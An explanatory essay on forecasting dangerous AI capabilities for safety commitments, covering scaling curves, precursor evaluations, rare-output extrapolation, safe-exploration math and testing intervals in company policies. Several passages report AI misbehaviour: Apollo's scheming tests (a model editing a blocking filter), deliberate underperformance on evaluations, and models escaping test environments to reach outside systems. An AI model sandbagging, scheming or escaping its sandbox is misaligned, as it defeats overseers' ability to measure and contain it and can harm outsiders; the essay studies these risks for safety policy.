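They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a public model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores began to rise. For exam questions and school mathematics, they could forecast the rise with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, but for everyday knowledge and grammar they needed about half. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 spanned a factor of 1,000 in computation, but only for problems that its small models sometimes solved.

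An error of 0.1 in loss also corresponds to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to LLaMA 2, a family of public models from Meta, using a set of hard programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16 percent. The researchers predicted that scores would begin to rise at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take a model of 325 billion parameters (range 250 billion to 500 billion). Meta never built a LLaMA 2 model that large, so nobody could check the prediction.

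To use this method on a weapons threshold, a developer would need to train a model on many worked examples of the dangerous task. The paper acknowledges that fine-tuning may also help less with tasks that combine many skills, which make up much of what an agent does.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when induction will appear within a single training run. Induction is the ability to predict B after A when B followed A earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it usually forms a component that looks back at the previous token, and Howe uses the formation of that component as an early warning.

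Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 percent of the training, and the order of the alarms across runs almost exactly matched the order in which induction appeared. A rule based on the training loss ordered the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the ability as it arrived.

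To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could never learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these set off the alarm. Howe then invented a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. When Howe changed the alarm to also require an early improvement in the model's behavior, the false alarms disappeared and the median notice in that language was 1,900 steps.

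The blind tests are the most convincing part. Howe published the rule before training new models under different conditions, then scored it once. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new language, with no false alarms. Later experiments showed that this was partly luck, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. A revised rule, which multiplies the time of the alarm by about 1.19, passed its own blind test in all five runs.

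These results extend only slightly beyond tiny models. The component also formed before induction in seven public series of models with up to about a billion parameters, but each series has only one run per setup, so it can't be used to test predictions for individual runs. Howe points out that most worrying abilities have no known precursor of this kind, and that a leading company trains its largest model once, with no comparison runs in which the ability is blocked. Even if both problems were solved, the alarm would come about 84 percent of the way to the ability, when the run was already well under way.

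### Tests meant to give early warning

Companies more often look for precursors in a model's behavior. They test for an easier ability that the dangerous one should require, and plan to act when a model passes. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines how well one such set of tests worked.

Scheming here means deceiving or subverting developers or users to pursue goals that conflict with theirs. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, built tests for two abilities that it thought scheming would require. The first was reasoning about oneself. In one example, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter is blocking the word, and edit the filter. The second was keeping track of what someone else knows, for example while organising a party without letting the user find out their baby's gender.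 In December, Apollo released tests of scheming itself. It later compared the two sets on 22 models, running each test 100 times per model. The tests had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints they gave.

An alarm works only if no model passes the threshold for scheming while still below the threshold for precursors. Apollo Research tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. A few pairs had low miss rates, but often because the condition was almost trivial to meet, for instance when the scheming threshold was 0.85. The easy precursor tests had some predictive value. The hard ones had none or were misleading, because they often depended on a single unlikely insight, such as suspecting that something was altering the model's output. Very capable models could score zero on them, so an alarm based on these tests might not have gone off while models learned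 to scheme.

The scheming tests may also be part of the problem. Precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a measure of general ability, but scheming scores correlated at only 0.41, perhaps because scheming scores depend on a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability. Inclination should affect scores on a biology test less. Apollo Research presents the work as an informal note and a small piece of evidence. But Apollo had the benefit of hindsight, and a developer choosing thresholds in advance would probably do worse.

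Apollo Research recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. A company can do this before releasing a model but not before training it.

### Rare answers among billions

A test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model may handle billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from the scale of a test set towards that of deployment.

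The researchers first estimate the probability p that a query will produce a harmful answer, either by putting the query to a model many times or by reading probabilities directly from the model. For most queries p is tiny, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest values. The researchers want to predict the highest p among, say, 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest of many random values, makes this possible. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel. They turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. In a Gumbel tail, the share of queries with scores above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

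log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that one query in n exceeds.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^-4. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A test with 1,000 queries, each tried once, would very probably have found nothing.

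Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent were. The average error across those settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off, although most of the probabilities involved were minute. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution. The method therefore overestimates the risk more often than it underestimates it, which is useful in a commitment.

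This extrapolation can still fail in the tail. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to work out how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer give little hint of the drop. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small test set might not reach the part of the tail that matters. They tested extrapolations of at most a factor of 1,000, far short of billions of queries. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but people trying to misuse a model will change their questions until something works.

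Repeating each query many times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates p more efficiently and uses the same theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries. Both methods need a finished model, so their results come too late for a commitment that restricts training.

### What cheap improvements can add

A developer tests a model with the tools and techniques it has at the time, and someone may find better ones soon after. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the benefit of such tools and techniques as a compute-equivalent gain, which applies the idea of effective compute to a single test. A gain of 5 means that the tool or technique raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

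They calculated the gains from other researchers' published results, and many of the figures are lower bounds.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Agent that plans and learns from mistakes | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
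| Web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | same |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | same |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5 and cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the same 1 percent line for post-training that counts towards a threshold. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, and a gain on one test may not carry over to others. They also didn't know how far the gains add up when someone combines several improvements, or whether they grow with model size.

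Gains of this size can easily make a forecast wrong. In the invented example from the discussion of scaling laws, the developer forecast a score of 64 percent, below the threshold of 70. On the same curves, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would raise the score to about 76 percent, and a gain of 20 would raise it to about 82. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

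A later comparison shows how much tooling still mattered for agents. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2 percent. The paper expected agents with simple tools to reach 90 percent about 22 months later than agents with the best tools. It also cites an estimate that the training computation of large models doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the 22-month gap corresponds to about a fivefold increase in computation, not counting better training methods. This is a rough conversion of a forecast, but it falls in the same range as the earlier figures.

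### How well people have forecast AI

Pimpale and colleagues, several of them at Apollo Research, forecast what the best agents would be able to do in January 2026. They extended the trend in users' ratings of new models, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into test scores. When they tried the method on past results, it was typically off by about 9.5 percentage points for the best models.

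| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple tools | Forecast for January 2026, best tools | Central date for a high score (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1, the level of human experts, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

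The dates for the first two tests assume the best tools. All the ranges extend much further towards late dates than early ones, so the method allowed more for delays than for faster progress. The researchers warned that the forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before companies began training models to reason at length.

That warning was about the right weakness, as companies went on to make large gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. Todd (2026), a writer on AI who had made public forecasts himself, describes these gains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also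 underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. The best score was already 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent in September 2026. Todd also expected AI to score 23 percent on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent a year early. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

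Safety commitments depend on what AI models can do, and nearly all the large errors in forecasting those capabilities were underestimates. Economic forecasts were not consistently too low. Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output so far.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were wrong. Progress sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought of a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a small step, when on a logarithmic curve it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

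Forecasts that are consistently too low weaken a commitment more than errors that fall evenly on both sides. Suppose a developer's forecasts are right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of five points. If it adds about eight points to each forecast, the finished model will exceed the resulting bound 5 percent of the time. If the forecasts are instead five points too low on average, and the developer doesn't know it, the model will exceed the same bound 26 percent of the time. Asking more forecasters wouldn't help much if they all extend the same trend and make the same mistake.

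The commitment also affects which forecasting mistakes a developer discovers. If a forecast is too high, the developer cancels the run and never learns that the model would have been safe. If it is too low, the run goes ahead and the model may cross the threshold. A developer can correct for a bias it has measured in the past, as Todd did, but the correction will be too small if progress speeds up again. Company leaders expected the most from their models, which made their forecasts the most cautious for safety, but they would have a reason to lower their forecasts if a high one meant cancelling a training run.

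## Training in stages, with checks and a safety margin

A developer that can't trust one long forecast can make a series of short ones. It trains slightly further than before, tests the model, uses the result to decide how much further it can safely go, and repeats. Forecasting across a doubling of computation is much easier than forecasting across a thousandfold increase, and each test shows how wrong the last forecast was. But the developer still has to make assumptions about what happens between tests, and researchers in safe exploration, a branch of machine learning, have set out exactly what those are.

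### Approaching a limit nobody has located

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, studied how to find the best of many options when some do harm and nobody knows which. One of their applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, which can help people recover from an injury. Doctors can choose from many patterns of stimulation. Some may hurt, and the only way to learn how a patient will respond to a pattern is to try it. The researchers wanted an algorithm that would find a good pattern without trying a painful one.

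Their algorithm, SafeOpt, needs users to supply at least one option they already know to be safe, since otherwise the first trial could do harm. It also needs a limit on how much the result can change between similar options, known as a Lipschitz constant. When the options lie along a single line, this is the maximum slope. Without this limit, an option right next to a safe one could be arbitrarily bad.

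SafeOpt then works in rounds. It uses the trials so far to calculate a range for each option that very probably contains the true result. It takes the lower end of a safe option's range and subtracts the most the result could fall between that option and a new one. If the answer is still above the limit for harm, the new option counts as safe. The algorithm then considers only the safe options that might be the best or might show that others are safe, and tries the one with the widest range. After each trial the ranges narrow, and more options can count as safe.

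Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability chosen in advance, SafeOpt tries only safe options and comes close to the best one it can reach. That may not be the best option overall. If better options can be reached only by going through unsafe ones, SafeOpt will never find them, and neither will any other method that takes only provably safe steps.

The probability in this proof covers all the trials together. If a developer tests ten times with bounds that each fail 5 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one bound fails. To keep the total at 5 percent, the developer needs bounds that each fail only about half a percent of the time. If its measurement errors follow a bell curve, it has to add about 2.6 standard deviations to each result instead of 1.6.

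### How long a step can be

With a dangerous ability, the developer wants to stay below a limit instead of above one, so it reverses the signs. It takes the highest value that the model's current score could plausibly have, and adds the most that the score could rise during the next stage of training. The total must not exceed the threshold:

upper estimate + maximum slope × step ≤ threshold

Rearranging this gives the longest step that is certain to be safe, if both inputs are right:

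largest step = (threshold − upper estimate) / maximum slope

Suppose the threshold is 50 points on some test, the upper estimate of the score is 38, and the score can rise by at most 10 points each time computation doubles. The developer can train for 12/10 = 1.2 doublings, bringing total computation to about 2.3 times its current level, before it has to test again. If the next upper estimate is 45, it can train for another half a doubling, or to about 1.4 times the computation used by then. At 48, it can increase computation by only about 15 percent. The steps become so short that the developer will eventually stop a little below the threshold, because testing again would cost more than the extra training is worth.

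Most companies would rather test at regular intervals, and the same formula gives the safety margin this requires. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase (two doublings), the score could rise by 20 points between tests, so it has to set its alert threshold at 30 and stop or strengthen its safeguards when the upper estimate passes that level. If it tested at every doubling, it could set the threshold at 40.

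The maximum slope is hard to estimate. In the invented example from the discussion of scaling laws, the score rose by about 1 point per doubling between 10 and 100 units of computation, then by about 4 per doubling up to 1,000 units, and by nearly 7 up to 10,000. If the developer had stopped at 100 units, with a score of 29 and a threshold of 40, and had used the steepest slope seen so far, the formula would have allowed 11 more doublings, or about 2,000 times the computation. But the score would have passed 40 before computation had grown tenfold.

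A fitted S-shaped curve has a maximum slope, which it reaches halfway up. On the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, a run with a total gain of 40 points improves by at most about 7 points per doubling of compute if the steepness B is 1, and about 14 if B is 2. But the developer needs to know the steepness and the ceiling before the score starts to rise, and it can't estimate either one well until much of the rise is over.

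If an ability appears abruptly, the maximum slope may be too large to be useful. Developers can reduce this problem by applying the formula to something smoother, such as success at each step of a task instead of success at the whole task, but they can't rule it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

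### What happened to SafeOpt's guarantee

SafeOpt's own history shows how people can lose a guarantee when they put a method to use. In the proof by Sui and colleagues, the range around each estimate extends √β standard deviations in both directions, where

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

B limits how complicated the unknown function can be, γ measures how much the trials could reveal about it, t is the number of trials, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Even if B is negligible and γ is only 1, ten trials with a 5 percent chance of failure require a range of about 210 standard deviations on each side. With ranges that wide, almost no new option would count as safe.

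Users therefore chose narrower ranges. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proven ranges with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. For instance, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) follows common practice and sets the scaling factor for its ranges to 2 in all experiments. Fiedler and colleagues recommend newer formulas that keep the guarantee and give ranges narrow enough to use. The formulas still contain a term like B, which is very hard to work out for a real problem, so the researchers also designed a version of the algorithm whose safety doesn't depend on such a term, though it still relies on the maximum slope.

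*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration* tries a range of values for the slope on a function that is steep far from the safety limit and nearly flat close to it. An earlier algorithm related to SafeOpt explored poorly when the value was too high or too low. A developer bound by a commitment runs unnecessary tests or stops early if it sets the slope too high, but can cross the threshold while following its own rules if it sets the slope too low.

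### A fourfold interval and a sixfold margin

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic applied much the same reasoning, measuring distance in effective compute. It promised to test a model for the next level of dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including partway through a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for the tests to give early warning, so that a model that only just triggered the warning would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold.

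In the worst case, a model falls just below the alert threshold at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has quadrupled to almost four times the alert threshold. The capability threshold is six times the alert threshold, which leaves a safety margin of a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

That factor of 1.5 has to cover everything else that could go wrong. Part of it allows for the time that testing takes, because Anthropic wanted to be able to continue training while testers worked. If effective compute grows in proportion to the computation used, and a run reaches the fourfold mark on day 60, it will use up the factor of 1.5 on day 90, so the testers have 30 days. On a cluster five times as fast, the run reaches the mark on day 12, and the testers have six days.

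Testing errors also use up the safety margin. If testers bring out only the ability they would expect from a model with half the effective compute, the alert comes at twice the effective compute it should. A model could then pass the capability threshold and reach eight times the effective compute of the true alert threshold before anyone noticed.

A larger gain from post-training, anything above 1.5, has the same effect. Most of the cheap improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied had compute-equivalent gains above 5. If someone finds an improvement worth 5 just before a fourfold rise is complete, the model is at 20 times the alert threshold. The tests every three months would eventually catch it, but by then the model might have been over the threshold for weeks. Anthropic expected that it might later need tests at every doubling, or a larger margin to allow for progress in post-training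 and elicitation. Testing at every doubling would leave a factor of 3 instead of 1.5.

This arithmetic assumes that models reach the alert threshold with a sixth of the effective compute they need to reach the capability threshold. The alert threshold is a score on a test, while the capability threshold is a level of real danger that no model has yet reached. To set the margin between them, Anthropic had to know how the ability would grow as effective compute increased sixfold, which is the forecasting problem again. The only direct way to check the margin is to train a model at the far end of it, which the margin is meant to prevent.

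Under the policy, if an alert came and the stronger security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and study whether the alert had come too early. If the margin turned out to be larger than six times and the model was not close to the danger, the company would write new tests, update the policy with its board's approval, and then continue. This is reasonable, since a badly placed alert would otherwise stop a harmless run indefinitely. But the company would be judging whether to move its alert threshold when leaving it in place was most expensive.

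### What Anthropic learned in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and listed four shortcomings. The most important one for late-observed triggers was that, in one unnamed domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic could not confidently predict margins with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

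So Anthropic fell back on assuming that abilities would rise at a limited rate, without putting a number on that rate. That was defensible for the models of 2024, which it judged to be well short of dangerous. But Anthropic could not tell from its experience up to that point how abilities would change near the threshold, where a margin matters most.

Some of the tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it had probably not missed much ability this way. But in the figures that Davidson and colleagues collected, both techniques were worth far more than a factor of 1.5 on some tests.

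The other two shortcomings were smaller. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in one test without updating the policy, and had finished its latest round of tests three days late. The delay gave the testers time to improve their elicitation. The company concluded that a three-month schedule led to rushed work.

The new policy, which took effect that month, kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit to six months. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no way to measure how much fine-tuning and other elicitation techniques add. Testing and the decision that followed should ideally take no more than about a month. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and required its testers to informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round.

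The step formula requires shorter steps near a threshold, which a fixed interval can't provide. A footnote in the 2024 policy comes close to this. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The footnote leaves this to the executive's discretion and has no rule for how much shorter the step should be.

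### Intervals in other policies

In a December 2025 comparison, METR found that nine of the twelve published policies dealt with when or how often to test. It described the typical pattern as testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Several companies' early policies gave numerical intervals, as Anthropic's did. The last column of this table shows how much of a sixfold margin each interval would leave for delays and errors.

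| Policy | Growth in effective compute between tests | Time between tests | Factor left from a sixfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | not fixed | 3 |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 1 |
| Naver, June 2024 | 6 times (in performance) | 3 months | 1 |

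OpenAI also promised to test after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Naver, a South Korean internet company, referred to a sixfold rise in performance and suggested computation as an indicator of it. Only Anthropic gave a figure for its margin, so the last column compares intervals and doesn't show how safe the other policies were. Google DeepMind could have made a sixfold interval work by setting its alert thresholds lower. A shorter interval requires more tests. While effective compute grows 64-fold, a developer has to test six times if it tests at every doubling, but only three times if it tests at every fourfold rise.

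Most of these numbers no longer apply. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped theirs in the versions they published in 2025. OpenAI instead tied testing mainly to the deployment of new systems, and Google DeepMind said it would test its most powerful models regularly.

Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, uses stages of development instead. The company runs initial tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and tests a model more deeply if these show signs of a dangerous ability. It repeats the initial tests at least every six months to catch improvements in post-training. A test during pretraining can keep a model from going far past a threshold, but the framework doesn't specify how much training may happen between tests.

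Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, chose a proxy trigger in 2024. It would begin full testing for dangerous abilities once one of its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run. This is easy to check. But a score at the end of a run can limit only the next run, so the possible overshoot is as large as the increase from one model to the next. The trigger also works only if a model reaches 50 percent before it gains the dangerous ability, and programming skill may not be a good guide to a model's knowledge of biology.

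The European Union's Code of Practice lets companies choose the interval. Under Measure 1.2, signatories carry out lighter tests, such as automated ones, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses when it runs, or what tools and permissions it has. The last two are useful because they cover improvements that an interval in training computation misses. If the results suggest a problem, the company has to assess the model more thoroughly. But the measure gives no formula or number for the maximum gap between trigger points, so a signatory could set them very far apart.

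Some companies now define the warning as an easier version of the dangerous ability. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could rule out the ability to automate AI research by showing that a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported in September that Google had added tracked tiers below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the weapons risk separately at each level. A lower tier is easier to understand than a multiple of effective compute, and testers can check it on a model that exists. It gives enough warning only if models take longer to move from the lower tier to the upper one than the company takes to test them and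 respond.

### From computation to the calendar

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, no longer has a compute interval. Instead, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with extra analyses of significantly more capable or riskier models in between. It still tests individual models.

A calendar schedule is safe only if progress does not exceed a certain speed. To illustrate a doubling in the speed of AI progress, Anthropic's policy uses a baseline in which computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. Over six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the baseline rate, which is less than the old fourfold interval, but ninefold at the doubled rate, which is more than the old sixfold margin. To keep growth between reports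 to threefold at the doubled rate, Anthropic would have to publish every three months, the shortest interval in its range.

A compute interval adjusts to this automatically, since faster progress brings the next test forward. But tests can then come due faster than testers can finish them. At the doubled rate, effective compute rises fourfold in less than four months, and by half in about five weeks. Testers who need a month would still finish within those five weeks, but with little time to spare.

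Governments could also limit how fast models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors with ever less human help. In terms of the step formula, such a limit would put a known ceiling on the step between two tests, however busy the testers were. Nobody could tell from the limit how much more dangerous a model could become within one step.

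### Testing a model before it is finished

Testers can score the unfinished model at a checkpoint, but the step formula requires an upper estimate for the finished model, which may score much higher.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had three responses to this. Testers would partly fine-tune a checkpoint before testing it, the safety margin would cover part of the remaining difference, and the company might later adjust the difficulty of the tasks to suit an unfinished model. At higher levels of danger, the company might put checkpoints through the full fine-tuning process. That would be the most informative approach but also the slowest, and it would create a copy of the model closer to the dangerous finished version.

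System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, sometimes list the versions tested. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic tested six: an early version with little fine-tuning, two trained to be helpful but given no training in refusing harmful requests, two release candidates, and the final model. Two months later, OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that it had run automated tests throughout training and on early checkpoints, then again on the release candidates. Testing several versions helps because the most dangerous one isn't always the one that customers receive. But all six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been through at least some fine-tuning, so tests on them could affect its release but came too late to stop the pretraining run.

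A capable model might also do badly on purpose. In 2023, Anthropic warned that a future misaligned model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities in some tests. By 2026 the leading companies treated this as a practical matter. The weapons chapter of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and in its August risk report Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. SafeOpt assumes that measurement errors are random and average out over repeated trials. But a model that underperforms deliberately may do so every time, and repeating the test would then only make the developer more confident in a score that is too low.

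### Results that arrive late

A developer can pause training during the tests or continue. If it pauses, the model doesn't get more dangerous, but the chips may sit idle. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a month would cost about $144 million. If it continues, the training done during the tests uses up part of the safety margin.

Quick automated tests reduce the delay. Anthropic planned in 2023 to start with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and to run the expensive ones only on models that did well. The European Code's lighter tests could serve the same purpose. The developer then relies on the quick test to signal possible danger, so it has to set the threshold low enough that no dangerous model scores below it. Models will often reach that threshold long before they are dangerous, and the developer will still need to run the slow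 tests.

The developer can add up everything that the safety margin has to cover:

safety margin = maximum slope × (interval + training during the tests) + gain from finishing the model + measurement error

Suppose the threshold is 50 points and the score rises by at most 10 points per doubling of computation. The developer tests at every doubling, and computation grows by another half a doubling while the testers work, so the score could rise 15 points between one test and the results of the next. Finishing the model could add another 12, and the measurement could be 4 points too low. The margin therefore has to be 31 points, which puts the alert threshold at 19. On a test with four answer choices, a model that guesses scores 25, so every model would set off the alert and the developer would learn nothing from it.

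The developer could shorten the interval, pause during tests, fine-tune each checkpoint more fully or build a more precise test. Each of these reduces one term in the sum, but each has a drawback. The developer could also choose a harder test on which weak models score close to zero, which leaves more room below the threshold but makes early progress harder to see. If none of this brings the alert threshold above the score a model would get by guessing, the developer can't keep its promise by testing in stages and needs its safeguards in place before the run starts.

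### When the test itself does harm

In SafeOpt, every measurement is also an action, so the algorithm never tries an option that it hasn't shown to be safe. Testing an AI model is close to harmless for many abilities, since a model that answers biology questions in a locked-down system can't hurt anyone, but it is less so when the model can act. People who write safety commitments tend to think of a test as a harmless step before the dangerous action.

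In 2026, models from several leading companies reached real systems outside the test environment during cybersecurity tests, including in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic found that in its own cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. The companies were running the tests to find out how dangerous their models were, and some of the harm from the tests fell on outsiders.

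Good testing practice makes such accidents more serious, because a model may be more dangerous during testing than when customers use it. To bring out a model's full abilities, testers give it software tools, plenty of time and a difficult target. Anthropic's 2024 policy also called for testing versions without safety training, because refusals can hide an ability that someone who stole the model could easily recover.

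The test then also has a late-observed trigger, because how strong the test environment must be depends on what the model can do, which the testers don't know until they run the test. One solution, based on the step formula, is to build the environment for the upper estimate instead of the expected result. If the last model could break out of a weak environment and the new one has four times the effective compute, the testers should assume that it might break out of a stronger one.

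Testers can also run the test in stages. The first round can take place on a network with no outside connection, with monitors watching and a person ready to stop the run. Anthropic's August risk report lists both isolation and monitoring during tests among the company's controls. If the results are far enough below the level at which a model could escape, the next round can be more realistic. On a sealed network, though, the model can't look anything up or download tools, so it may do worse than it would in a real attack. Testers have to add that difference to their upper estimate, and they can measure it directly only by giving the model the access they withheld.

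## Letting expectation count as the trigger

Testing in stages finds a dangerous ability only after some version of the model has it. A commitment can apply earlier if its trigger is what the developer expects of the coming model, since the developer can examine its own forecasts before training starts. The developer then promises to have its safeguards ready once it has good reason to think a model will have the ability.

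Commitments use three kinds of wording to let expectation count as the trigger. In some, the duty begins when the developer expects the model to have the ability. In others, it begins when the developer can no longer rule the ability out. The rest use a proxy trigger that is known in advance, such as the amount of computation planned for training.

### Expected, forecasted and foreseeable

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, imposed duties on the company when it reached, or was "forecasted to reach", a given level of risk. For example, if it forecast a high level, it had to harden its security by the time a model reached that level. The 2025 version, which METR quotes, requires safeguards "even during the development" of models with the most dangerous level of abilities, called Critical. A developer can have those safeguards ready in time only by forecasting, whether or not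 the rule mentions forecasts.

Under Measure 4.2 of the European Code of Practice, signatories must act if the risks from a model are unacceptable, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be. Under Measure 4.1, they define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

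If a commitment applies only when a company "expects" something, a company that never makes a forecast may never trigger it, because expecting depends on what the company actually believes. A company can't avoid a "reasonably foreseeable" trigger this way, because that depends on what a competent developer would have foreseen.

Either wording needs a time limit, because most developers expect that some future model will be dangerous. *AI and Biological Risk* forecasts that AI will help novices develop novel biological weapons in early 2028. A developer that agreed with this in 2026 would already "expect" the ability, but would hardly have to protect its current models against it. The Code limits the duty to what will happen soon, and one of Anthropic's commitments about competitors refers to a model that it "will imminently develop". Neither gives a number of months.

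### Safeguards until the danger is ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which included stronger security against theft of the model's weights and filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model was over its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, but it had not established that the model was over the threshold either, and it called the step precautionary and provisional. Under its policy at the time, it had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the same protections.

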